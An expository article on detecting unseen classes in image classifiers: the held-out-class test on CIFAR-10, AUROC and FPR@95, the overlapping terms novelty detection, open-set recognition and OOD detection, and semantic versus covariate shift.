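# Detecting unseen classes from the same dataset: out-of-distribution detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition

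## How a classifier is tested on classes it has never seen

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four of vehicles (aeroplane, car, ship and truck). Suppose a researcher trains an image classifier, a program that gives every picture one label from a fixed list, on only the animal classes and then shows it a picture of a truck. The list has no label for trucks or for "something else", so the classifier labels the truck as one of the six animals, perhaps with high confidence. It does the same with every picture of the other vehicles. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), attribute this to the closed design of deep networks, which forces a choice among the known classes whatever the input.

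Classifiers used outside the laboratory often encounter kinds of object they were not trained on. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of self-driving cars, where forcing each object into a training category could lead to unsafe decisions. A safer classifier would also flag pictures that seem to belong to none of its classes. Researchers check for this ability with the held-out-class test, in which they train a classifier on some classes of a dataset and then see whether it flags examples of the remaining ones. A known class is one the classifier learned to recognise in training. An unseen class is one absent from its training data, and it is also a held-out class if the researchers deliberately removed it from the same dataset.

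### From picture to score

The flag has to come from numbers that the classifier already computes. In the small network that Vaze and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, nine layers of filters reduce each picture to 128 numbers, called its features. A final layer holds one set of 128 weights for each known class. It multiplies the features by each set and adds up the products, which gives six raw numbers, the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

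probability of a class = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all known classes

For example, softmax turns logits of 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 into roughly 81%, 11%, 4%, 1.5%, 1.5% and 0.5%. The six percentages always add up to 100%, so nothing is left for an unlisted class. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 3 from all six leaves the percentages unchanged. A picture with low logits throughout can therefore still get 81% for one animal.

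The top probability should therefore not be read as the chance that the label is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. When they gave a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, the average was 72%. Both figures are far too high, but the top probability still tended to be lower on strange inputs than on correctly classified ones, and that tendency is enough for a detector to use.

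A score is any single number computed for an input so that inputs from known classes tend to get higher values than inputs from unseen ones. The simplest is the top softmax probability. Comparing the score with a threshold turns the classifier into a detector. Neal, Olson and colleagues give the usual rule in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (2018), which is to output the predicted label if the top probability exceeds the threshold and "unknown" otherwise. The score is chosen separately from the network. Gillis and Trappenberg organise their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), around this division between the method that produces a prediction and the measure that summarises its uncertainty. One trained network can supply many scores, and most comparisons in this field are between scores computed from the same network.

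### The held-out-class test, step by step

The researcher first splits the classes into known and unseen. Neal and colleagues, whose protocol later work adopted, drew six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random as known and left four unseen. They did the same with two sets of digit images, and for TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, they kept only 20 as known. The split need not be random, and *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the one described at the start, with the four vehicle classes unseen. That split is rather unusual, since a random draw will often leave cats known and dogs unseen.

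Researchers then train the classifier on only the training images of the known classes. The same restriction applies to tuning and pre-training. A researcher who picks the learning rate or the amount of image distortion that best separates the unseen classes has indirectly used those classes in training. Vaze and colleagues instead tuned such settings on a fifth of the known-class training images, which they had set aside. Pre-training is the earlier training on a large general collection from which many networks start, and that collection may include the unseen classes. In their ImageNet experiments, a vision transformer detected unseen classes better than its accuracy would predict, and they noted that its pre-training had included some of those classes. For their tests on bird species, cars and aircraft, they did not start from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, because it contains some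 of the same classes.

Both groups then go through the trained network, and each image receives a score. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a six/four split gives 6,000 known-class images and 4,000 unseen-class ones. The known-class images must also be new to the network, because otherwise it could do well by recognising individual pictures from its training. The test measures only whether the known-class images score higher than the unseen-class ones. Confidently classifying a dog as a cat does not lower the result, since both are known classes. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* criticises the test for ignoring such errors, and studies commonly report closed-set accuracy, the accuracy on test images of the known classes, alongside the detection result.

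Finally, the researcher draws a new split, trains a new network from scratch and repeats the test. Researchers usually use five splits and report the mean result.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Most studies summarize a detector's scores with a single number so that detectors can be compared. This number is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random example from a known class gets a higher score than a random example from an unseen class. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

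For example, suppose three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unseen images score 0.7 and 0.4. Pairing each known image with each unseen one gives six pairs. The known image scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so five of the six are in the right order and the AUROC is about 83%. *In or Out?* (2023) specifies that a tie counts as half a pair.

The curve in the name comes from sliding the threshold down through the same five scores:

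| Accept scores of at least | Known images accepted | Unseen images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

The same 83% is also the area under the curve that plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unseen images accepted. The curve's height is 2/3 over the left half of the plot and 1 over the right half, so the area is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6.

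AUROC is computed over every threshold and depends only on the order of the scores. If all five scores are halved, the AUROC is still 83%, although a threshold of 0.5, which used to accept all three known images, would now reject everything. Neal and colleagues wanted a measure that evaluated the detector separately from the choice of threshold, because nobody knows at training time how common unseen classes will be in use, so any threshold would be arbitrary. A detector with a good AUROC still needs a threshold before it can be used. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, points out that a detector in use runs at a single threshold. In its harder cases, a detector could rank inputs well and still do badly at the threshold set for it.

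FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, does fix a threshold, chosen so that 95% of the known-class examples pass. It measures the share of unseen examples that also pass, so lower is better. In the toy case, all three known images must pass to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 0.6. The unseen image with a score of 0.7 then passes too, so FPR@95 is 50%, a poor result even though the same five scores give a respectable AUROC of 83%.

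Papers differ in which data they treat as the positive class, which matters when comparing their results. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the known data, as above, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses the anomalous data, so its threshold catches 95% of the anomalous cases and its false positive rate measures false alarms on normal ones. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but use opposite conventions without explanation. A researcher can set the threshold for the first convention from known-class data alone, but the second also requires anomalous examples, which are supposed to be unforeseen.

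Neither measure depends on how rare images from unseen classes are. Suppose FPR@95 is 40% and one image in a hundred belongs to an unseen class. Of 10,000 images, 9,900 are known, and the detector wrongly flags 495 of them. It catches 60 of the 100 unseen ones, so only about one alarm in nine is genuine. In the CIFAR-10 test, which has 4,000 unseen images and 6,000 known ones, eight in nine of the same detector's alarms would be genuine. Hendrycks and Gimpel were aware of this problem and also reported a measure that does depend on the proportions.

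### What the figures depend on

On CIFAR-10, Neal and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 67.7% for the top softmax probability, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across their five splits. Their own method reached 69.9%. The gain is smaller than that standard deviation but could still be meaningful, because some splits are harder than others for every method. A gap of two points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better unless both are tested on the same splits.

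Vaze and colleagues later raised the 67.7% to 90.1% with the same score and the same type of network, mainly by training the network better. The older networks had gone through their training images 30 times, the newer ones 600 times and with stronger image distortions. AUROC therefore depends on both the network and the score, so a comparison between scores is unreliable if one of them is given a weaker network.

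The choice of unseen classes also matters, more than their number does. Openness, an older measure of difficulty, uses only the number of classes. It is one minus the square root of the fraction of classes in the test that are known, so a test with six known classes out of ten has an openness of 0.23. Vaze and colleagues tested the effects of both number and choice on a classifier of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unseen classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points. Replacing unseen classes distant in meaning from the known ones with closer ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

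Many studies use an almost identical procedure to test something else. They train on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and take the unfamiliar images from a second dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel used scene photographs, for example, and the top softmax probability reached an AUROC of 95%. Another common choice is Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of digits cropped from street photographs. These studies usually call the unfamiliar images out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they are drawn from a different distribution than the training set, but in practice the term often just means that they come from another dataset. The same network can be tested on any number of second datasets, while the held-out-class test needs a new network for each split.

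Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared detection of street numbers with detection of held-out CIFAR-10 classes. With the top softmax probability as the score, AUROC was 93.65% for street numbers and 91.78% for held-out classes. The gap is small, and the figures are not directly comparable because the first came from a ten-class network and the second from six-class networks. Wang and colleagues found a much larger difference inside the network, where they recorded the strongest response at four successive stages. Held-out classes looked much like known ones in the early stages and diverged only later, whereas street numbers already produced very different responses near the input. Their explanation is that early filters react to edges and texture, which held-out photographs share with the training set and street numbers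 do not. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since it consists of histograms for a few networks, but it fits the visible differences between the images.

Two questions remain about the held-out-class test. The first is whether to call it anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition or OOD detection, since researchers have not used these names consistently. In the same paper as the scene photographs, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a text classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects and called the other five out-of-distribution too. The AUROC was 75%. The second question is which scores do well on the test. The top softmax probability is available from any classifier without extra work. Researchers have since designed many methods to flag OOD inputs, but have usually tested them on second datasets. It is far from clear that a method that is good at detecting street numbers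 among animals will be better than the top softmax probability at detecting a dog among cats.

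## Anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection

Hendrycks and Gimpel called their five left-out newsgroup subjects out-of-distribution. Neal and colleagues ran the same kind of test on images and called the problem open-set learning. Other researchers would call both experiments novelty detection. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the confusion over names to research communities that share a goal but have worked in isolation. The names have slightly different meanings, which depend on what the system learns from, what it should flag and what else it has to output.

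### Four tasks and their origins

Anomaly detection is the oldest of the four. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace it to a 1969 definition, which covers observations that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They point out that someone still has to choose a measure of deviation and decide how much counts as marked. In practice, the developer defines what is normal, and the system has to flag everything else. Yang and colleagues give the example of a "not-hotdog detector", for which hot dogs are normal, whether French or American, and steaks, cats and dogs are anomalies. The system only has to label each input as normal or anomalous, so it does not have to tell normal classes apart even if the data contain several.

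Anomalies can be sensory or semantic. A sensory anomaly belongs to the normal class but looks wrong, like a damaged product on an assembly line or a forged painting. A semantic anomaly belongs to a different class. To test for semantic anomalies, researchers often train a system on one digit from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and check whether it flags the other nine.

Yang and colleagues treat novelty detection as the same problem as semantic anomaly detection, because it covers only new classes. The main difference they see is that anomaly detection treats the flagged example as an error, a fraud or an attack, whereas novelty detection treats it as something to learn from. Salehi and colleagues instead distinguish the two by their training data. Anomaly detection uses unfiltered data, which may contain a few anomalies, while novelty detection uses a clean set. The held-out-class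 test meets the condition for novelty detection, because the researcher removes every image of the unseen classes before training.

Yang and colleagues also divide novelty detection into one-class, with a single known class, and multi-class, with several. Both label each input as known or new, but their methods can differ a great deal. A researcher who has several labelled classes can train an ordinary classifier and use its probabilities. With only one class, there is nothing to tell apart, and a network can meet its training objective by giving every input the same output. Salehi and colleagues report that one well-known method collapses in this way if it trains for long enough. They reserve the name novelty detection for the one-class case and treat it as the extreme form of open-set recognition.

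Open-set recognition goes back to work by Scheirer and colleagues in 2013. The system must classify examples of the known classes correctly and reject examples of all others. Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Class Discovery*, illustrate this with a face-recognition system at the door of a building, which must identify employees and reject strangers instead of matching each one to the most similar employee. The usual threshold rule does both tasks, since it outputs either a known class or "unknown".

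OOD detection in deep networks began with a paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which appeared in 2016 and was presented at a conference in 2017. An OOD detection system usually has to do the same two jobs as an open-set recogniser, classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting the rest, but most researchers have tested it with OOD inputs from a second dataset.

The table sets out the four tasks, mostly as Yang and colleagues define them.

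| Task | Training data | What the system should flag | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Examples of what is normal, sometimes with unnoticed anomalies among them | Sensory: normal objects that look different. Semantic: objects of another class | Normal or anomalous |
| Novelty detection | Clean examples of one class or of several | Examples of any other class | Known or new |
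| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of several classes, preferably nothing else | Examples of any other class | The name of a known class, or "unknown" |
| OOD detection | Usually labelled examples of several classes, sometimes with extra images that stand in for OOD data | Examples from a different distribution, in most tests a second dataset | The name of a known class, or "out-of-distribution" |

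Outlier detection and novel class discovery are easy to confuse with the four tasks in the table. Outlier detection has no separate training stage and looks for odd examples within one given collection, for instance to clean a dataset. Novel class discovery, the subject of Troisemaine and colleagues' survey, starts from unlabelled examples of new classes and sorts them into groups, which none of the four tasks requires.

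### Where the held-out-class test belongs

Yang and colleagues use the same split of MNIST, with six digits known and four unseen, to illustrate both multi-class novelty detection and open-set recognition. The two tasks differ in what the researcher measures. Suppose two networks both reach an AUROC of 90%, but the first classifies 95% of the known digits correctly and the second only 60%. They are equally good novelty detectors, but the second is a worse open-set recogniser because it misclassifies many of the digits it accepts.

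The held-out-class test is therefore multi-class novelty detection if researchers score only whether the system separates known from unseen classes, and open-set recognition if they also score whether it names the known classes correctly. Most studies report AUROC and closed-set accuracy separately, which measures both abilities but does not show how they interact at a given threshold. Some instead use a joint measure, setting the threshold so that the system accepts a fixed share of unseen examples, such as a tenth, and then counting the known examples it both accepts and labels correctly.

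Yang and colleagues explain that open-set recognition also discourages the use of additional training data, because it aims for a theoretical guarantee that bounds the risk from unknown inputs. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a collection of extra images, may break this condition. A study that uses it to detect held-out classes is still novelty detection, but a strict reader would no longer call it open-set recognition.

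These definitions settle which names fit the test. They do not yet show that it has more in common with novelty detection and open-set recognition than with the usual OOD test on a second dataset. That claim rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Researchers collected the images of the known and the unseen classes in the same way.
2. The unseen images therefore mostly lack the marks of a foreign source, such as a different camera, image format or kind of scene.
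3. An unseen class differs from the known classes much as the known classes differ from one another.
4. Novelty detection and open-set recognition are defined by the appearance of new classes.

A detector therefore has to succeed on held-out classes by detecting new kinds of object, as those two tasks intend, and cannot rely on changes in the kind of picture.

### Do the held-out images lack the marks of a foreign source?

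Ahmed and Courville (2019) make the best-known case for this part of the argument in *Detecting semantic anomalies*. They object to the custom of training on CIFAR-10 and testing on noise, house numbers, scenes or TinyImageNet. Noise, numbers and scenes differ so much from photographs of single objects that simple image statistics are enough to separate them. TinyImageNet is closer, but a detector may only be learning to spot the quirks that every dataset gets from the way its makers collected and processed it. TinyImageNet also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, as does CIFAR-10, so some of its supposedly unfamiliar images show familiar classes.

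Ahmed and Courville built a detector that uses only colour values, to test how little information a detector needs. It fits three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 in each colour channel, then scores an image by how probable its pixels are, ignoring shape. They measured its performance by average precision. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar, and average precision averages this over all thresholds, weighting each by how many additional unfamiliar images it catches. A random score gets an average precision equal to the share of unfamiliar images in the test.

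The colour detector reached an average precision of 96.8% and 99.0% on two versions of TinyImageNet, 99.8% on resized images from LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs, and 99.2% on iSUN, another set of scenes. It did badly only on cropped LSUN images, with 58.1%, where a simple measure of how many edges an image contains reached about 87.5%. When Ahmed and Courville instead held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn, the colour detector's average precision fell to 11.17%. A random score would get 10%, because one test image in ten belongs to the missing class. Average precision depends on the proportion of unseen images in the test, so the drop from 99% to 11% exaggerates the contrast somewhat. But 11% is still close to chance, so colour statistics are almost no help in identifying the missing CIFAR-10 class.

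Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, report that the resized LSUN images in common use contain artificial noise from faulty resizing. In earlier work, the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, had reached an AUROC of 98.2% when distinguishing CIFAR-100 from these images. When Kim and colleagues resized the scenes properly, they obtained 51.76%, hardly better than guessing. Part of the drop could be due to their training on 40 of the 100 classes instead of all of them.

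Even when images of every class are collected in the same way, their backgrounds can differ by class. Aircraft appear against the sky and ships on water. Ahmed and Courville noticed the same thing in ImageNet, where people usually photograph ringneck snakes in their hands because the snakes are small, and race cars on race tracks. A detector could flag these images from the hand or the track alone, without using any features of the snake or the car. The colour detector does not rule this out, because a hand has features other than its distribution of colours. Premise 2 therefore does not always follow from premise 1.

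Ahmed and Courville's results partly show how much this matters. With the top softmax probability as the score, average precision was 22.5% when race cars were the held-out class, compared with an average of 21.5% over all ten kinds of car. For ringneck snakes it was 20.2%, compared with an average of 18.6% over nine kinds of snake. Both differences are smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Held-out aircraft were easier to detect than the average class in CIFAR-10 (43.3% against 34.9%), but slightly harder in STL-10, a similar dataset with ten classes (19.2% against 21.1%). One plausible reason is that a background only gives a class away if no known class shares it, and birds also appear against the sky. Results from so few classes cannot show that backgrounds are harmless, but they don't suggest a large, consistent advantage. As a precaution, Ahmed and Courville hold out different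 classes in repeated trials, so that one lucky split does not favour a detector that exploits backgrounds.

### How far an unseen class is from the known ones

If the researcher draws the held-out classes at random, premise 3 is true on average. Every class has the same chance of being left out, so the expected difference between an unseen and a known class equals that between two known classes, whatever the measure of difference. This need not hold for a split chosen by hand. If all the CIFAR-10 animals are known and all the vehicles are unseen, every unseen class is further in meaning from the known classes than the known classes are from one another.

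An average can also hide large differences between held-out classes. CIFAR-100 contains orchids, sharks, skyscrapers, babies and tractors, so two classes from the same dataset may have very little in common. Even in CIFAR-10, Ahmed and Courville found that average precision for the top softmax probability depended heavily on which class was held out. It was 49.1% for deer and 46.6% for birds but only 14.1% for automobiles, close to the 10% expected from a random score. The classifier had presumably learned trucks and confidently labelled automobiles as trucks. Similarity in meaning does not explain all of the variation, though. Cats and dogs are equally similar whichever is held out, yet average precision was 38.1% for cats and 25.4% for dogs.

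Researchers can deliberately choose unseen classes that resemble the known ones. Ahmed and Courville took five groups of related classes from ImageNet, such as twelve breeds of hound and six kinds of spider, and held out one member at a time. They had in mind practical uses such as a website that identifies species from visitors' photographs, which should refer an unknown species to an expert, and a medical tool, which should detect an unfamiliar disease. In both cases the new class closely resembles the known ones, and the system may have few training images.

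The table gives the average precision for the top softmax probability and for ODIN, a dedicated OOD detector that rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before scoring it. The ImageNet rows come from their experiments with rotation prediction and show the results without that extra task.

| Classes, one held out at a time | Random score | Top softmax probability | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
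| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| STL-10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| Hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Cars | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Colubrid snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

Both scores beat a random one everywhere, but only slightly for snakes and spiders. ODIN's average was higher in every row, by half a point to three points, although it did worse on some individual classes, including automobiles and dogs in CIFAR-10. Ahmed and Courville used the same ODIN settings throughout because they thought it unrealistic to tune them on examples of the anomalies. ODIN did not always lead in Kim and colleagues' experiments two years later. Its AUROC on unseen classes was 72.8% on CIFAR-100, against 72.2% for the top softmax probability, and 77.4% against 77.5% on ImageNet.

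Ahmed and Courville got a larger improvement by changing the training. They gave the network a second task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, in the hope that it would learn more about the shape of objects. On CIFAR-10 this raised the average precision of the top softmax probability from 34.9% to 40.2% and closed-set accuracy from 96.0% to 96.8%. On the ImageNet groups the gains were below two points. They also warned that higher accuracy alone does not ensure better detection. When they hid a random patch near the centre of each training image, accuracy rose by 0.2 points but average precision fell by 0.5. That fall is smaller than the spread between runs, so it only weakly supports the warning. Vaze and colleagues also later improved detection of held-out classes by a very large amount, mainly through better training.

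CIFAR-100's classes come in 20 groups of five, such as flowers or large carnivores. Kim and colleagues took two random classes from each group as known and left the other three unseen, so every unseen class has two close relatives among the known ones. They call such classes near-OOD and data such as house numbers far-OOD. For the top softmax probability, AUROC was 72.2% on the unseen classes, 74.9% on house numbers, 70.5% on the properly resized scenes and 70.7% on textures, so the unseen classes were no harder to detect than scenes or textures. In a similar test on ImageNet, the near-OOD classes were harder, with an AUROC of 77.5% against 80.7% to 83.3% for food, miscellaneous objects and places. These labels reflect how the researchers chose the data and predict difficulty only loosely.

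### Whether OOD detection includes this test

Premise 4 is true but incomplete, because many researchers also define OOD detection by new classes. The dispute over names is largely about this definition.

Some papers distinguish the fields by the source of the data. In Salehi and colleagues' diagram, the unfamiliar examples in novelty detection and open-set recognition come from the same dataset as the known ones, while those in OOD detection come from a different dataset. Troisemaine and colleagues consider open-set recognition and OOD detection very close in setting and goal, with the source of the data as the main difference. By this criterion, the held-out-class test is not OOD detection.

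The rule describes common practice well, but it has awkward consequences. By this rule, Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose paper founded the field, misnamed their own newsgroup experiment. Many open-set recognition studies would also be reclassified, because they take their unseen classes from other datasets. Bendale and Boult's work is hard to classify because, according to Ahmed and Courville, they used classes that later versions of ImageNet had dropped, which are neither part of the training dataset nor really foreign to it. Salehi and colleagues concede that the definition of open-set recognition doesn't limit where the unseen examples come from.

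Yang and colleagues argue instead that, for most tasks, "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels, so an OOD example is one whose class is not among the known ones. They acknowledge that open-set researchers split one dataset while OOD researchers add others, but say that both are solving the same problem. Under this definition, the held-out-class test is a valid test of OOD detection. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey about recognising and learning new objects, still uses their framework to connect the fields.

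Under this definition, the many studies that used TinyImageNet as OOD data for CIFAR-10 would have to remove the cats and dogs from TinyImageNet. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. In medical imaging, for instance, a cautious system may have to reject any image that deviates from its training data, even if the class is known. What counts as out-of-distribution then depends on the application, so it is difficult to tell from the name alone what a study has tested.

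Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, sort the tasks by how much the new data differ from the training data. Open-set recognition assumes that the unseen classes are fairly close to the known ones, anomaly detection looks for examples that deviate strongly, and OOD detection covers the whole range. A random split of the CIFAR-10 classes would then usually be open-set recognition, though a split between animals and vehicles might not be.

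The definition by labels seems better for the task itself, because it states what the system is for and does not depend on who collected the pictures. However, the source of the data is more informative for interpreting a published figure. The colour detector, for example, would have looked excellent in most of the usual OOD tests but was useless on held-out classes. The argument for grouping the held-out-class test with novelty detection and open-set recognition therefore counts against the usual OOD test on a second dataset, but not against OOD detection as Yang and colleagues define it.

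Ahmed and Courville avoid the choice by using a different term, semantic anomalies, for examples that differ in a way that matters to the task. Which differences matter depends on the context. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognises objects should recognise the bed without becoming less certain because of the kitchen. In object recognition the relevant change is usually a new class, so they recommend held-out classes as the default test. They advise against the one-class version, in which one CIFAR-10 class is known and the other nine are unseen, because real one-class problems tend to involve subtle variations of the same object rather than nine very different ones.

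### The proposal to merge the tasks

Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, treat these tasks as one problem at different levels of difficulty, where the names indicate how far the test data depart from the training data. Kim and colleagues go further and propose a single task, unknown detection, which also includes failure detection, or flagging every input that the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier of lions and tigers mistakes a tiger for a lion, that picture counts as unknown, and so do pictures of a leopard and an aeroplane. Only inputs that the classifier labels correctly count as known. The reasoning is that a user who is about to rely on a wrong label does not care why it is wrong.

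Their measure follows from this definition. They rank all test images by confidence and accept the most confident first. At each stage they compute the error rate among the accepted images, counting every image from an unseen class or a foreign dataset as an error. The area under the curve is the average of these error rates, so lower is better. In the CIFAR-100 version, an ensemble that averages the predictions of five networks had the best score, 0.732, compared with 0.773 for the top softmax probability of a single network. ODIN and ReAct, a detector that cuts off unusually strong responses inside the network, both did worse than the single network, at 0.802. The ensemble also came first on ImageNet.

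A single figure like this depends on the mixture of test images. Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test has 4,000 images of known classes, 6,000 of unseen classes and 23,640 from far-OOD sources, of which 10,000 are random noise. Unseen classes make up less than a fifth of the test, and noise nearly a third. The ensemble detected noise much better than the single network did, with an AUROC of 95.0% against 72.1%, but it was only slightly better on unseen classes, with 75.5% against 72.2%. Some of its lead on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from noise images, which few applications will encounter. The ImageNet test contains no noise, so this can't explain the ensemble's lead there.

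The separate results, which a combined score would hide, also weaken the case for merging the tasks. Kim and colleagues argue that the tasks are fundamentally the same, but they found that each method they tried worked only on a particular kind of unknown. Methods that were good at finding misclassified images tended to do poorly on OOD data, and some popular OOD detectors made it harder to find misclassified images. No method was much better than the top softmax probability at detecting unseen classes closely related to known ones.

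Applications also differ in which inputs they should treat as unseen classes. Kim and colleagues note that a classifier of dog breeds needs to reject a new breed, but a classifier that only tells dogs from cats does not.

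## A new class and a new data source are different changes

A picture can be unfamiliar to a classifier of dogs and cats because it shows a horse, or because it is a charcoal drawing of a dog. Semantic shift means that the test data contain classes absent from the training data, such as the horse. Covariate shift means that the classes stay the same but other properties of the input change, such as style, camera or background. Two standard test sets with covariate shift are ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, which collects paintings, origami, tattoos and toys that depict ImageNet classes.

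The usual OOD test uses a second dataset, so it changes both the classes and the data source. The held-out-class test is supposed to change only the classes. Whether it does depends on what counts as a change of class, and the textbook definition doesn't make this clear.

### The flaw in the textbook definition

Let x be an input and y its class. The joint distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), which describes how common each picture is, and P(y | x), the probability of each label given the picture. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of the training and test data. Wang and colleagues begin with the textbook division into two types:

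| | P(x) | P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | stays the same |
| Semantic shift | stays the same | changes |

The definition of covariate shift makes sense. If charcoal drawings become more common, a drawing of a dog still shows a dog. The definition of semantic shift, however, does not fit a new class, because a new class brings new pictures and so changes P(x). Suppose the six CIFAR-10 animals are known and the test images come equally from all ten classes. Truck pictures rise from none of the training data to a tenth of the test data, while cat pictures fall from a sixth to a tenth.

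Relabelling does fit the definition, as when biologists split one bird species into two and the photographs stay the same. A detector that uses only the photographs can't detect this change, because its score depends on x alone. If P(x) is unchanged, the distribution of scores is also unchanged, and the AUROC between images from before and after the change is exactly 50%. Taken literally, the textbook definition would therefore make semantic shift impossible to detect.

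A held-out class nearly fits the definition of covariate shift. People would label a truck picture "truck" whether or not the training set contained any, so the labelling rule stays the same and only the frequency of truck pictures changes. But P(y | x) is undefined in the training distribution for pictures that never occur there, so we can't use the formula to decide whether a held-out class counts as covariate shift.

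Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, avoid the contradiction by defining semantic shift through labels alone. The test and training classes must not overlap, but P(x) may change freely. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, street numbers meet this condition just as trucks held out of its training data do, so the definition cannot distinguish a new class in the same data source from one in a new source.

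### Two kinds of attribute

Wang and colleagues offer a better definition later in the same paper. They imagine that each picture arises from a hidden state z, which stands for everything that determines what the picture looks like:

z ~ P(z), attribute i ~ P(attribute i | z), x ~ P(x | z)

The attributes are properties such as colour, texture or the shape of a bird's beak. Semantic attributes, written Y_S, are those that determine the class. Covariate attributes, Y_C, can vary without changing it. Each type of shift then has its own condition:

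- semantic shift: P_test(Y_S) ≠ P_train(Y_S)
- covariate shift: P_test(Y_C) ≠ P_train(Y_C)

In a pure semantic shift, the semantic attributes change but the distribution of the covariate attributes stays the same. P(x) may also change, because the picture depends on both kinds of attribute. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle in daylight is a semantic shift, and the system needs to flag it as unknown. A car at night is a covariate shift. The object may be familiar, but the system could recognise it less reliably, which calls for a different warning.

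By this definition, the held-out-class test is close to a pure semantic shift but not quite one. In a pure semantic shift, the unseen classes would have the same mix of backgrounds, poses and lighting as the known ones. Held-out classes may not, because both kinds of attribute depend on the same z and so can occur together, as ships and water do. Even so, Ahmed and Courville found no consistent sign that distinctive backgrounds made held-out classes easier to detect.

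The definition also requires someone to decide which attributes are semantic. Wang and colleagues concede that no single way of describing distribution shift is best, and some cases remain difficult under any definition.

### Cases where the label does not settle the matter

Suppose a classifier learns to tell dogs from vehicles and then receives a picture of a cat. If any new label counts as a semantic shift, this is one. But the training pictures are equally consistent with separating dogs from vehicles and separating animals from vehicles. If the known class is animals, the cat is an unusual member of that class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call this a semantically grounded covariate shift.

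As Kim and colleagues noted, whether a new breed counts as a new class depends on the classifier's purpose, but that purpose may not be clear from the training data. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, which could be meant to distinguish breeds or just dogs from cats. The purpose is clearer when there are more known classes. If a classifier was trained on 100 bird species, there is little reason to think the relevant difference is anything other than species.

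Other cases are difficult because the photographs fit more than one class. C-OOD, a benchmark for ImageNet classifiers, includes "basin" as an unseen class, while the known ImageNet classes include "lakeside". The two are far apart in WordNet, the tree of concepts from which ImageNet takes its classes, yet many of the photographs could carry either label. It is reasonable for a detector to accept such a photograph as familiar, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

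Each photograph of a viola or violin has one correct label, but people can hardly tell the instruments apart without comparing their sizes side by side, so some photographs labelled "viola" probably show violins. The labels "aqualung" and "scuba diver" can both be correct for the same photograph, because nearly every photograph of an aqualung shows a diver wearing it.

Labels can also overlap because one class contains another. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found "pastry dough" among the unseen classes of ImageNet-O, an earlier test set, although "dough" is a known class. *Species*, a test set from outside ImageNet, includes a mushroom that belongs to the known class "agaric".

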